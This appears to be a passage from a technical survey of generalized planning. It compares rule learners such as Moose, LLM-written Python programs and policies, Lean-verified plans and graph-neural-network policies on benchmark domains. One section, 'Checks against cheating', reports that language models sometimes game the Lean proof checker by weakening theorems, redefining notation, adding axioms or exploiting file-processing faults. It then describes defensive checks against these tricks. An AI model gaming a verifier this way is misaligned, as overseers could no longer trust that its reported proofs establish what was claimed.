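- The goals are independent. If the planner achieves them one at a time, in any order and with any shortest plan for each, it always ends with all of them true.
- Some fixed number C limits the length of the shortest plan for each goal.

The proof relies on the fact that, apart from the names of the objects, there are only finitely many plans of length at most C for a single goal. A large enough training set includes them all. But the number of such plans can grow exponentially with C, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a particular training set is large enough.

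The limit C excludes clearing a block x, even though this task has only one goal, because the plan gets longer with every block above x. It also excludes deliveries on road maps that can be arbitrarily large. Goal independence excludes Blocksworld in general, since building one part of a tower can interfere with building another.

Planning can be hard even when the goals are independent. Any problem with a single goal satisfies independence trivially, including the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, which is PSPACE-hard. If a shortest plan for each goal can also be found in polynomial time, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time. But if only some orders of the goals work, the problem becomes NP-complete.

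The researchers tested the independence condition on common planning domains but did not prove that it holds there. They took instances from 38 competition domains and achieved the goals one by one in a random order. This produced valid plans in 590 of the 1,184 cases that finished. Every finished case produced a valid plan in 13 domains, but none did in Blocksworld.

Even if neither condition holds, any plan that Moose returns is valid, though Moose may fail to find one. A rule applies only if every fact that its actions require is true, so Moose never attempts an inapplicable action. It reports success only when all the goals are true, and it reports failure if no rule applies or if it detects a cycle.

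### Cost, coverage and plan quality

The researchers compared Moose with LAMA and with a sketch learner by Drexler, Seipp and Geffner. For the sketch learner, the table gives the best of three settings for each domain. The results for Moose and the sketch learner are averages over five runs.

| Domain | Moose's learning time (seconds) | Moose's rules | Solved by Moose (of 90) | Solved by the sketch learner | Solved by LAMA |
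|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 202 | 167 | 90 | 0 | 49 |
| Ferry | 9 | 5 | 90 | 67 | 69 |
| Gripper | 10 | 4 | 90 | 59.6 | 65 |
| Logistics | 71 | 90 | 89.6 | 0 | 77 |
| Miconic | 12 | 11 | 90 | 72.6 | 77 |
| Rovers | 534 | 88 | 90 | 0 | 66 |
| Satellite | 514 | 13 | 90 | 34.6 | 89 |
| Transport | 21 | 5 | 90 | 63 | 66 |

The sketch learner learned Ferry, Miconic and Transport faster than Moose, but it learned nothing for Barman, Logistics and Rovers within 12 hours and 32 gigabytes of memory. Moose never used more than a gigabyte. In Ferry, Moose learned from instances with one or two cars and solved instances with up to 974 cars. It also solved all 360 instances of four domains with numerical variables, while the next best planner solved 262.

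These results are very strong, but the domains suit the method. The researchers removed route-finding from Rovers and Transport, which keeps the plans for single goals short. However, Moose also did well in domains that don't meet the theorem's conditions. In the test of independence, only 41% of the finished Barman cases and half of the Satellite cases were valid.

Moose's plans were better than LAMA's in five of the eight domains and worse in Gripper, Logistics and Satellite. Moose treats each goal separately, which can be wasteful. In Gripper, it moves one ball per trip, which takes about four actions per ball. When set to regress pairs of goals together, it learned to carry two balls at once, and its plans became 25% shorter. But the number of rules rose, from 88 to 2,450 in Rovers, which made the program slower to run.

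The rules can also speed up a planner that looks for the shortest plan, by restricting its search to actions that some rule could begin with. With this restriction, the optimal planner SymK solved about 183 of 240 instances, compared with 154 without it.

Every plan it found in these tests was optimal. The researchers prove that its plans are always optimal if the training set is large enough, the two earlier conditions hold, and some order of the goals allows shortest plans for the individual goals to add up to a shortest plan for the whole problem. They show why the last condition is necessary with a small counterexample that has two goals, each two steps away. Achieving them separately takes four steps, but a longer route to the first goal achieves both in three.

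## Programs written by language models, and proofs checked by Lean

BFGP needed 45 minutes to find an eleven-line program for sorting a list. A language model can write a much longer program in a single reply, in an ordinary programming language such as Python. The program may be wrong, so most work on this approach is about testing and repairing it. In 2026, researchers also had a model write proofs that its programs solve every instance in a class, and checked the proofs by computer.

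### Summarize, propose, write, repair

In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a PDDL domain and two training instances. They asked it first for a short summary of the domain, then for a strategy, and finally for a Python function that takes an instance and returns a plan. They told GPT-4 that a simple strategy without search exists. Without this hint, it often proposed a search algorithm, which would have been just another planner.

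Their system then ran the function on the training instances. When the function failed, the system sent GPT-4 one of four kinds of feedback and asked for a correction:

- the Python error message;
- a notice that the function had not finished within 30 seconds, with the line it had reached;
- a mistake in the format of the plan, such as a missing bracket;
- advice from VAL, a standard program for checking plans, about which action had an unmet precondition.

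GPT-4 had up to four attempts at repair. The table gives average coverage over ten runs, with 30 test instances in each.

| Domain | Full method | Without repair | With meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 100% | 62% | 11% |
| Delivery | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Gripper | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Ferry | 80% | 26% | 0% |
| Heavy | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Spanner | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Miconic | 1% | 0% | 0% |

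For the last column, Silver and colleagues replaced every name in the PDDL files with a label such as "predicate1". This would not affect an ordinary planner, but GPT-4 relied heavily on the names.

A program usually solved either all the test instances or none, so 90% mostly means that nine out of ten runs produced a fully working program. Programs that solved the training instances almost always solved the larger test instances too.

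PG3, an earlier method that searches for lists of rules, solved every test instance in the six domains that researchers had used before, but none in Heavy. In Heavy, a robot must stack items in a box with the heaviest at the bottom, and the domain only specifies which of any two items is heavier. PG3's rules can't express "heavier than all the others", whereas a Python program can find the heaviest item with a simple loop.

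In Spanner, GPT-4's failures started with its choice of strategy. It usually proposed collecting all the spanners and then tightening all the nuts, and it often assumed that the agent could walk back along the corridor. In the version that Silver and colleagues describe, both nuts and spanners are spread along the corridor, so this strategy takes the agent past nuts that it can't return to. Miconic was difficult because the instances have several buildings, each with its own lift, but the domain has no predicate for buildings. GPT-4 had to infer them from which floors are above which.

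### Debugging the strategy before the code

GPT-4 tended to make small, local corrections, which don't help if the whole strategy is wrong. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) therefore ask the model to write its strategy as pseudocode, a structured outline with loops and conditions. They test this strategy before the model writes any code.

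A computer can't run pseudocode, so the model follows it instead. Given a small instance, the model writes the plan that the pseudocode prescribes, and VAL checks the plan. If the plan fails, the model must identify the faulty step and explain the fault before rewriting the pseudocode. In Logistics, for example, one plan included a step to load a package onto a plane while the package was still inside a truck. The model traced the error to a missing instruction to unload the truck at the airport.

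This test is imperfect. VAL is always right about whether the plan is valid, but a plan can be invalid because the model made a mistake while following correct pseudocode.

The model repairs its Python code in the same way, explaining each error before correcting it. If the repairs fail, it writes a new program from the same pseudocode. To get a different program, Stein and colleagues reorder the objects and goals in the example they show the model.

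They tested four models on 17 domains, with six small instances per domain for debugging. The best configuration used DeepSeek-V3.2 and averaged 82% coverage. Silver and colleagues' original method reached 56% with the same model, and a reimplementation with updated prompts reached 68%. In 14 domains, the best of three runs solved every test instance, including those in Spanner and Miconic.

Each addition helped. With GPT-4o, the full method averaged 60% coverage, compared with 49% without debugging the pseudocode, 48% without the explanations of code errors, and 40% when the model could write only one initial program.

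A classical planner with a 30-minute limit solved 98% of the test instances, more than the programs did. But on the instances both solved, the best DeepSeek programs were faster 97% of the time, and their plans were only about 10% longer on average. Generating programs for all 17 domains with DeepSeek cost about $5.50.

Stein and colleagues also read the programs that had reached 100% and concluded that each one solves every instance its domain's generator can produce. A generator is the program that researchers use to create test instances, so the conclusion covers only instances that meet the generator's restrictions. The Ferry programs, for example, work for any number of cars and locations, but only if no car starts on the ferry and the goal doesn't mention the ferry's location. Most of the programs loop over the goals and achieve them one at a time, so a larger instance just takes more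 repetitions of the loop.

This is a class-wide argument, but it relies on people reading each program correctly, and only the generator's code defines the class.

### Does the model need the names?

A model might have seen solutions to these standard domains during training. To test this, Stein and colleagues gave seven domains new but meaningful names. In their renamed Ferry domain, a squirrel jumps between trees to move nuts. GPT-4o's average coverage stayed at 76%, although in Spanner it fell from 33% to zero. With meaningless names, the average fell to 35%.

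Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, found less dependence on names than Silver and colleagues did. With meaningless names, their programs still solved every test instance in Ferry, Miconic and Spanner, but did much worse in Blocksworld and Satellite. They used newer models and a different type of program, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference between the two studies.

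Their programs are policies that choose one action at a time. A wrapper around each policy checks that it has chosen an applicable action and, if it hasn't, picks one at random. The planner returns a plan only when it reaches the goal, so every plan it returns is valid, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the goal or even to stop.

For each domain, Chen and colleagues had three models write ten policies each, and kept the one that did best on ten small instances. These policies solved 563 of the 900 test instances from the 2023 planning competition's learning track, compared with 557 for LAMA. They solved all 90 instances in each of six domains, but only 23 in total in the other four. Some plans in Transport were about 100 times as long as LAMA's, partly because the policy sometimes chose random actions that undid earlier ones. Using search in the domains where the policy did badly on the small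 instances raised the total to 630.

### Evolving programs for shorter plans

*GenePlan* aims for plans that are short as well as valid. It keeps a collection of Python programs and scores each by the average length of its plans on five to ten training instances, with a large penalty for every instance the program fails to solve. It then repeatedly selects a few programs, shows them to GPT-4o with their scores and error messages, and asks for a better program that combines and modifies them. Once there are ten new programs, it keeps the best ten of the old and new ones and starts the next generation.

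The chance of selecting a program with score f is proportional to

$$e^{-f/T},$$

where T falls from 50 to 10 during each generation. At first, a program that averages 20 actions is only 1.2 times as likely to be selected as one that averages 30. By the end, it is 2.7 times as likely, so the search concentrates on the better programs.

The evaluation covered six existing domains and two new ones that GPT-4o could not have seen. A method's score on an instance is the length of the best known plan divided by the length of its own plan, or zero if it finds none. GenePlan averaged 0.91, close to the 0.93 that LAMA averaged with a 30-minute limit. Silver and colleagues' method with GPT-4o averaged 0.64. GenePlan's largest improvement over that method was in Miconic, where GenePlan scored 0.98 and the other method solved nothing. GenePlan did worst in a new domain about running a research group,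 where it scored 0.71 and LAMA scored 1.00.

Evolving a program cost $1.82 on average and took about 11 minutes. The program then took about half a second per instance. In a new trading domain, where LAMA was slow, evolving a program saved time overall from the second instance on. In a hiking domain that LAMA solved in under three seconds per instance, it would take about 355 instances to recover the initial 11 minutes.

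GenePlan produced no working program when the names were meaningless. It also failed in Sokoban, where GPT-4o wrote a search algorithm that solved none of the instances, while a classical planner solved most of them.

### Rules proposed by a model and checked exhaustively

Running a Python program on an instance shows what happens in one run. Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, in *Prompt, Prove, Patch*, instead have a model write rules over description-logic features, the form of policy that D2L learned. Such a policy may allow several actions in a state, so a verifier explores every state that the policy could reach on a training instance. It either proves that every permitted run ends at the goal or returns a counterexample of one of two kinds:

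- an open state, where the policy allows no action although the goal does not hold;
- a cycle, which the policy could follow forever.

The model, ChatGPT 5.5, starts with an empty policy and revises it after each counterexample. Another tool lists simple features that distinguish the failed states from others. The model usually used this list to identify what kind of distinction was missing, then wrote a more complex feature itself.

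In Delivery, where a truck carries packages to different places on a grid, the first policy it proposed was already correct on every training instance:

| Condition | Required change |
|---|---|
| a package on the truck is at its destination | deliver it |
| the truck is carrying packages, but none is at its destination | move closer to a destination of a carried package |
| the truck is empty, and an undelivered package is here | pick it up |
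| the truck is empty, and no undelivered package is here | move closer to an undelivered package |

D2L's policy for this task worked only when all packages had the same destination. The new policy needs a feature of complexity 18, the distance to the carried package's destination. Methods that list all candidate features in advance have to stop at a low complexity, because the list grows exponentially. A language model can write one complex feature without listing the rest. The most complex feature in these experiments had complexity 100.

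The grammar can also follow one relation and then another, so the resulting Logistics policy can test whether a package is already in its destination city. Bonet and Geffner's features could not express this test.

Drexler and colleagues tried 15 domains, most with about 100 training instances. In 14 of them, the verifier proved the final policy correct on every solvable training instance. In Floortile, the proof still failed on 3 of 100 instances after the model had made 329 revisions. The Floortile policy nevertheless solved all 100 larger test instances, while LAMA solved none. This is possible because the proof covers every run that the policy permits, while the test follows only one run per instance.

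Overall, the policies solved 1,370 of 1,410 generated test instances, compared with 1,207 for LAMA. All 40 failures were in Driverlog, in which drivers as well as packages have destinations. The features can measure the distance from a set of drivers to a set of destinations, but not from each driver to that driver's own destination. If one driver is at another's destination, the distance between the sets is already zero, so the policy cannot reduce it further.

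The proofs cover only finite sets of instances, because the verifier has to list every state the policy can reach and can't do that for an infinite class. Drexler and colleagues leave proofs for whole families of instances to future work.

### Spanner in Lean

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a generalized plan and a proof that covers the whole class of problems. It writes them in Lean, which is both a programming language and a language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

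In their version of Spanner, the one-way corridor runs from a shed, where a man starts, to a gate, where all the loose nuts are. Each spanner can tighten only one nut. Collecting all the spanners first, the strategy that failed for Silver and colleagues, is correct for this class of problems.

A converter written in Python, with no language model involved, first translates the PDDL domain:

- Objects become numbers. In an instance with two spanners and two nuts, the man Bob is 0, the spanners are 1 and 2, the nuts are 3 and 4, and the shed is 7.
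- Each predicate becomes a function that returns true or false, so "Bob is at the shed" becomes `at_p 0 7 = true`.
- The goal specifies for each fact whether it must be true, must be false, or doesn't matter.
- Each action schema becomes two functions, one for its preconditions and one for its effects.

Leaving out the checks on object types, the preconditions for man m to walk from a to b look like this:

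```
def walkPre (a b m : ℕ) (s : State) : Prop :=
  s.dynamic.at_p m a = true ∧
  s.statics.link_p a b = true
```

The state has a static part for facts that no action can change, such as the links between locations, and a dynamic part for everything else. The effect function for walking changes the man's location and copies all other facts.

For whole plans, the function `ValidPlan` requires each action to be applicable when its turn comes, and `runPlan` computes the final state. Stein and colleagues argue that a single action has the same effect in PDDL and in Lean, and extend this to whole plans by induction. A plan that is correct in Lean is therefore also correct when translated back to PDDL.

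### Which instances count

The user describes the class with two predicates, `ValidInit` for initial states and `ValidGoal` for goals. For Spanner, their conditions include the following:

- There are at least as many spanners as nuts.
- No location can be reached from itself by following links.
- All nuts are loose at the start.
- The goal requires every nut to be tightened.

The second condition uses transitive closure, which Lean can define directly. The conditions must also exclude every unsolvable instance, or the theorem would be false.

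### The program and its theorem

GPT-5.6 Sol's program for Spanner is about 100 lines long. In outline, it does this:

```
solve:
    find the man and his location
    pick up every usable spanner there
    while there is a next location,
          for at most as many walks as there are objects:
        walk to it and pick up every usable spanner there
    for each loose nut:
        tighten it with a usable spanner the man is carrying
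```

If the example instance has one spanner at each of the two locations between the shed and the gate, the program returns seven actions: three walks, two pickups and two tightenings.

The program limits the number of walks because Lean generally allows proofs about a function only if it can establish that the function always ends. Termination, which is hard to prove for other kinds of generalized plan, is therefore proved before the main proof begins. But the limit could also stop the program before the man reaches the gate.

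The theorem to be proved is that, for every state s and goal g,

$$ValidInit(s) \wedge ValidGoal(s,g) \;\Rightarrow\; ValidPlan(\pi,s) \wedge SatisfiesGoal(runPlan(\pi,s),g),$$

where π is the plan that `solve` returns for s and g. Both conclusions are necessary, because `runPlan` applies actions even if their preconditions don't hold.

For Spanner, the proof has to show that the limit is high enough. Because the links contain no cycle, the man never visits a location twice, so he can't need more walks than there are objects. The proof must also show that he doesn't run out of spanners. If he did, the program would skip the remaining nuts and return a plan that misses the goal. He has enough because he has collected every spanner, there are at least as many spanners as nuts, and each nut uses up one.

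The Lean proof has no gap like the one in Francès and colleagues' informal argument for Spanner, although it is about a different plan.

### Writing the proof in one piece or lemma by lemma

The process starts with pseudocode strategies from Stein and colleagues' 2025 method, revised where necessary. GPT-5.6 Sol turns each strategy into a Lean program. Lean checks the code, the program runs on six small instances, and VAL checks the resulting plans in PDDL. The first version of the program passed in 10 of the 13 domains, and the second version passed in the other three.

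The model then receives the program, the translated domain and a set of helper lemmas. A separate program, again without a language model, generates many of these lemmas from the PDDL. They state simple facts that must still be proved in Lean, such as that walking doesn't change what the man is carrying.

In the basic method, the model writes the whole proof at once. If Lean rejects it, the model receives the error message and writes the whole proof again, up to six times. This worked in seven domains, after two to four attempts. In the other six domains, the model replied straight away that the proof was too complex to write in one piece.

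For those six domains, Stein and colleagues asked the model for a proof sketch that states every lemma the proof needs. The model may prove some lemmas immediately and leave others for later. Their system adds the lemmas to the Lean file one at a time. If Lean rejects one, the model repairs only that lemma, adding others if necessary, and everything Lean has already accepted stays in place. The system accepts the theorem only when its proof depends on no unproved lemma, and stops if the same lemma fails six times in a row. This method succeeded in five of the six.

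### Checks against cheating

Language models sometimes get Lean to accept a file without proving the intended theorem. A model could weaken the theorem by adding assumptions, or leave the theorem's text unchanged but redefine the notation so that the theorem means something easier to prove. It could also add an axiom that assumes what it was supposed to prove, or exploit a fault in how Lean processes a file piece by piece.

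The system runs four checks to prevent this. It rejects code that changes how Lean reads later code, such as custom notation or macros. It verifies that the finished file contains exactly the required theorem and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Finally, it rebuilds the file from scratch and runs a separate checker on it.

### Proofs for twelve domains

| Domain | Method | Replies needed for the proof | Lemmas and definitions the model wrote for the proof | Total time (minutes) |
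|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | whole proof | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Ferry | whole proof | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Hiking | whole proof | 2 | 16 | 12 |
| Delivery | whole proof | 3 | 15 | 13 |
| Grippers | whole proof | 3 | 23 | 13 |
| Logistics | whole proof | 3 | 46 | 20 |
| Satellite | whole proof | 4 | 17 | 27 |
| Miconic | lemma by lemma | 11 | 27 | 25 |
| Blocksworld | lemma by lemma | 24 | 42 | 30 |
| Goldminer | lemma by lemma | 36 | 71 | 47 |
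| Spanner | lemma by lemma | 36 | 46 | 49 |
| Rovers | lemma by lemma | 45 | 66 | 54 |
| Transport | both tried | no proof | – | – |

The times include generating the program, which never took more than about five minutes. Most of the work was in the proof.

Lean can check proofs about programs with branches and nested loops, which Fang and colleagues had to exclude from the solver-based proofs described earlier. But no algorithm is guaranteed to find such a proof, so the method depends on the language model to find one.

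The 2025 programs solved at most 60% of the Rovers test instances in any run. Rovers is also the only one of the 13 domains where nobody had previously shown by hand that a program solves the whole class. In the other domains with proofs, Lean confirmed what people already had good reason to believe.

The Transport program passed all six debugging instances and solved every easy and medium instance from the 2023 competition's learning track. It may well be correct for the whole class, but the model could not prove it. A failed proof attempt gives no counterexample, so it doesn't show whether the program is incorrect or the model failed to find a proof that exists.

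Stein and colleagues chose the 13 domains from the 17 in the 2025 study. They left out Gripper because it resembles Grippers, and Beluga because language models have trouble finding any generalized plan for it. They left out Minigrid and Visitall because it is hard to specify which of their instances are solvable. The success rate of 12 out of 13 therefore applies to domains that have a known strategy and whose solvable instances are not too hard to specify.

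### What the guarantee rests on

People write the class descriptions by hand, based on the instance generators, example instances and the PDDL domains. Lean can't check whether a description matches the intended class. A condition may be too strict, as in Grundke and colleagues' first description of the sandwich domain. If two conditions contradict each other, no instance is valid and the theorem holds for any program, even one that does nothing. A sensible precaution is to check that a large set of known instances satisfies the conditions.

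The user also supplies invariants, facts that hold in every reachable state, such as that every nut is either tightened or loose. These are less of a risk because the model has to prove that every action preserves them, and Lean checks these proofs too. But the invariants are also part of the definition of a valid initial state, so an invariant that is false in some intended initial states would exclude those instances without warning.

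Lean checks the final program regardless of where its idea came from, so starting from known strategies doesn't weaken the theorem. But it does limit what the experiment shows about automation, because the 2025 method had already done most of the work of finding a strategy, and Stein and colleagues revised the results before GPT-5.6 Sol wrote any Lean code.

The converter accepts only part of PDDL. Preconditions, effects and goals must be simple lists of facts that are true or false, without alternatives ("A or B"), quantifiers or action costs. Stein and colleagues say that supporting more of PDDL would require changing only the part of the converter that reads the input.

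The converter is ordinary Python code, and the argument that it preserves the meaning of a PDDL domain is on paper, not in Lean. If the converter dropped a precondition, Lean could accept a proof about the wrong domain. Checking plans against the original PDDL with VAL gives some protection, but this covers only the debugging instances. The converter is the same for every domain, however, so people need to check it only once. The same is true of Lean's kernel, which is small and which many other projects rely on.

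## Neural policies compared with synthesized plans

A trained neural network can also act as a generalized plan. It scores each possible next step, and the agent takes the best-scoring one. Researchers train such networks on small instances and test them on larger ones, much as they do with learned rules. But a network's strategy is spread over thousands of numerical weights, so people can't read it the way they can read the four rules for Gripper.

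### One set of weights for any number of objects

An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so a network built for five blocks can't take a problem with six. Toyer and colleagues avoided this limit in 2018 with Action Schema Networks. *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (2026) describes these as networks that mirror a domain's action schemas. Each action and each fact of an instance has its own unit, and an action's unit connects to the units for the facts in its preconditions and effects. All actions from one schema share weights, so weights learned on five blocks also fit the larger network for fifty.

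Later policies mostly use graph neural networks, which have one node for each object. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, describe a version for planning states, the relational graph neural network or R-GNN. It scores a state as follows:

1. Every object starts with a vector, a list of 64 numbers that are all zero.
2. For every fact that is true in the state, a small network takes the vectors of the objects in that fact and computes a message for each of them. Each predicate has its own small network, which all its facts share.
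3. Each object combines its messages by taking roughly the largest value at each position. Another small network uses the result to update the object's vector.
4. After 30 rounds of steps 2 and 3, the program adds up all the vectors, and a final network turns the sum into one number, V.

V estimates how many actions away the goal is. The network receives the goal as extra facts with their own predicates, so "b2 should be on b1" also produces messages. To choose an action, the program computes V for every unvisited state that one action can reach and moves to the state with the lowest value. Excluding visited states prevents endless loops, but the program can still get stuck or wander for a long time. Ståhlberg and colleagues count a run as a failure if it hasn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

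With 30 rounds, information can travel across at most 30 facts. Suppose the goal is to clear x, which is at the bottom of one of two towers of 100 blocks. The tops of both towers are so far from x that the network computes the same value for unstacking either one. The policy over features doesn't have this problem, because n counts the blocks above x however tall the tower is.

To train the network, Ståhlberg and colleagues use instances small enough for a breadth-first search to find the exact distance V* from each state to the goal. Training reduces the average error |V* − V|, where V is the network's estimate. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), the same researchers had trained networks without using such distances or requiring shortest plans. They also found that reinforcement learning aimed at exact shortest distances generalized less well where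 finding shortest plans is NP-hard.

### Two deliveries that look the same

More rounds would help with tall towers, but graph networks of this kind cannot detect some differences however many rounds they run, because they can distinguish only what a formula of C₂ (first-order logic with two variables and counting) can express. C₂ also limits the feature grammar that Bonet and Geffner used.

A C₂ formula can't test whether a package is already in its destination city. It has only two variables, so to get from the package's location to the city, it must reuse the variable that referred to the package, and it can then no longer check that city against the package's destination.

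A small Logistics example shows the effect on a network. Cities A and B each have a truck and an aeroplane at the airport. Package p1 is at location a1 in city A, and p2 is at b1 in city B. There are two possible sets of destinations:

| | p1 must go to | p2 must go to | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First instance | a2, in city A | b2, in city B | 8 actions, by truck |
| Second instance | b2, in city B | a2, in city A | 20 actions, by truck and aeroplane |

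In both instances, each package has a current location and a destination, and each city contains one current location and one destination. Every object therefore receives the same messages in both instances in every round, so V is the same for both. Training cannot make V equal 8 for one instance and 20 for the other.

The 2022 work got around the limit by adding derived facts to the state, such as which city a package is in, but someone has to know which facts are missing.

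### Vectors for pairs of objects

The 2024 version, R-GNN[t], has a vector for each pair of objects instead of each object. It also adds "triangle" facts that link three pairs, (o, o′), (o′, o″) and (o, o″), which let the network combine two relations into one. With t = 1, it adds a triangle fact only if o and o′ occur together in some fact, and o′ and o″ do too. Higher values of t allow longer chains.

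In the first Logistics instance, one triangle goes from package p1 through its current location a1 to city A, and another goes from p1 through its destination a2 to the same city. Both send messages to the pair (p1, A), which can therefore record that the package is already in the right city. In the second instance, the messages go to two different pairs, (p1, A) and (p1, B).

A network with a vector for each triple of objects would also be expressive enough, but it would need 125,000 vectors for 50 objects, compared with 2,500 for pairs. Ståhlberg and colleagues compared the plain network with R-GNN[1] and with Edge Transformers, which also work on pairs of objects and process every possible triangle.

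| Domain | Training and validation instances | Test instances | Plain R-GNN | R-GNN[1] | Edge Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, several towers | 4–9 blocks | up to 20 blocks | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Miconic | 1–10 passengers | 22–60 passengers | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gripper | up to 14 balls | 16–50 balls | 100% | 61% | 22% |
| Logistics | 2–5 cities | 15–19 cities | 50% | 100% | 0% |
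| Visit all cells, given as coordinates | up to 21 cells | up to 100 cells | 25% | 100% | 15% |
| Grid, with keys and locks | small | more keys and locks | 45% | 75% | 5% |
| Rovers | 3–8 waypoints | 21–39 waypoints | 45% | 70% | not suitable |

C₂ is enough for the first three domains but not for the others. The extension fixes Logistics completely but makes the results in Gripper worse. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute this to the large number of messages, which slows training so much that it may not have finished in the 12 hours allowed.

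The way a domain is encoded also affects what a neural policy can learn. A plain R-GNN can learn to steer a robot around obstacles if every cell of the grid is an object. If the objects are the x and y coordinates instead, it can compute only the distance that ignores obstacles. On small grids encoded with coordinates, the plain R-GNN solved 60% of the test instances, while R-GNN[1] solved all of them.

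Edge Transformers did badly, although in theory they can express more than the plain network. Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism is the cause, because its output depends on the number of objects and so takes unfamiliar values on larger instances. In 2024, Rossetti and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers on example plans, and Aichmüller and colleagues count that work among the state of the art.

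### Scoring actions instead of states

A policy that scores states has to process every state it could move to next, and larger instances usually offer more moves. Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, train networks that process only the current state s and estimate, for each applicable action a, the cost Q(s, a) of reaching the goal if the agent starts with a. Across ten domains and three types of network, this was on average 4 to 18 times faster than scoring states.

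At first the resulting policies were very poor. The training data came from optimal plans, which contain only the action the planner took in each state. If the goal was five steps away, the network learned to score that action at about 5, but nothing stopped it from scoring all the other actions at about 5 too. Müller and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training,

$$\sum_i \max\{0,\; h^*(s) + 1 - Q(s,a_i)\},$$

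where h*(s) is the true distance to the goal and the $a_i$ are the actions the planner did not take. In the example, each of these must now score at least 6. This is slightly wrong when two actions are equally good, but the planner's action still gets the lowest score.

They then tested the policies on larger and larger random instances until coverage fell below 30% or the instances reached 100 objects. The table gives the largest size reached by the R-GNN versions. The last column is for a refined penalty that also uses a lower bound on the true cost of each action.

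| Domain | Objects in training instances | Scoring states | Scoring actions, no penalty | Scoring actions, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 2–16 | 52 | 5 | 55 |
| Childsnack | 8–38 | 71 | 16 | 100 |
| Floortile | 7–18 | 8 | 8 | 62 |
| Logistics | 6–40 | 47 | 50 | 100 |
| Rovers | 10–26 | 53 | 36 | 100 |
| Transport | 6–38 | 72 | 46 | 100 |

The Logistics result is surprising because these are plain R-GNNs, with no vectors for pairs of objects. The network does, however, have an extra node for each applicable action, connected to the objects the action involves. Random instances may also rarely contain the symmetry that makes two deliveries look the same. Even when a network cannot express a policy that is correct for the whole class, its coverage can still be high.

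### The same 900 instances

Several groups have used the test instances from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition, which has 90 in each of ten domains. The table compares three neural policies with LAMA and with the rule-based policies in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote these rules, and only the Sokoban policy uses search.

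| Domain | Müller and colleagues, scoring actions | Aichmüller and colleagues, one action at a time | Aichmüller and colleagues, with lookahead | Drexler and colleagues, rules | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 71 | 76 | 90 | 90 | 61 |
| Childsnack | 49 | 41 | 64 | 90 | 35 |
| Ferry | 61 | 62 | 80 | 90 | 69 |
| Floortile | 34 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 11 |
| Miconic | – | 84 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
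| Rovers | 34 | 27 | 67 | 90 | 70 |
| Satellite | 60 | 51 | 88 | 90 | 89 |
| Sokoban | – | 14 | 13 | 40 | 41 |
| Spanner | – | 90 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Transport | 67 | 74 | 86 | 90 | 66 |
| Total | – | 519 | 668 | 850 | 562 |

The studies used different time limits. Müller and colleagues allowed one minute per instance, Aichmüller and colleagues 15 minutes without lookahead and an hour with it, and Drexler and colleagues 30 minutes for both their rules and LAMA. The rules still clearly did best, since they won or tied in every domain against networks that had more time. The Python policies of Chen, Zenn and colleagues, which are also synthesized plans, solved only 563 of these instances, fewer than the best network.

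Aichmüller and colleagues trained their Floortile policies by trial and error, with success as the only reward. They write that the domain gives a weak training signal because a policy learns little when a robot paints itself into a corner. Müller and colleagues trained their policies on optimal plans and solved 34 instances, so at least part of the difficulty comes from the training rather than the networks.

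In Childsnack, the difficulty is instead the number of applicable actions. The initial state of the hardest instance has 47 million, and listing them can take ten minutes. Any policy that scores every applicable action will struggle here, but a rule that first picks a child and then a suitable sandwich doesn't need to list them all.

Lookahead also helps networks cope with the limits of C₂. On a separate set of 100 Logistics instances, Aichmüller and colleagues solved 25 by choosing one action at a time and 97 by using lookahead with their new encoding. The training instances had at most 26 objects, and the test instances had up to 120.

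### Costs and plan quality

Neural policies take a lot of computing time to train. Ståhlberg and colleagues trained three networks per domain for 12 hours each on a graphics processor, and Aichmüller and colleagues trained five with the same limit. Moose, the rule learner in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)*, took nine minutes or less per domain. The rules of Drexler and colleagues usually took two hours or less. Most policies without search cost between $1.07 and $2.46 in model fees.

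Networks also need more computation per instance. According to Ståhlberg and colleagues, one evaluation typically takes tens of milliseconds, and a policy that scores states must evaluate every successor. At 20 milliseconds per evaluation and 100 successors, choosing each action would take two seconds, although processing the successors in batches shortens this. By comparison, Drexler and colleagues solved most of their test instances in under a second, with less than 100 megabytes of memory.

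Neural policies can produce short plans. In Gripper, a version of the pair network without triangles averaged 98 actions on instances with 16 to 50 balls. That is about three actions per ball, which is what a robot needs if it always carries two balls at once. D2L's policy and Moose's standard rules take about four per ball. The plain R-GNN solved the same instances but averaged 266 actions, so a network that reaches every goal may still have learned a poor strategy.

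In Blocksworld, Müller and colleagues' policy solved more instances than LAMA, and its plans were shorter on average (232 actions compared with 289), even though larger instances usually need longer plans.

### Working without a model

The competition's instances come with a complete PDDL domain, which favours synthesized plans. Chen and colleagues distinguish five levels of access that an agent can have to its world:

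- It acts once, with no way to start again.
- It can start again after each attempt.
- It has a simulator and can try any action in any state.
- It knows the exact probability of every outcome.
- It has a structured description, such as a PDDL domain.

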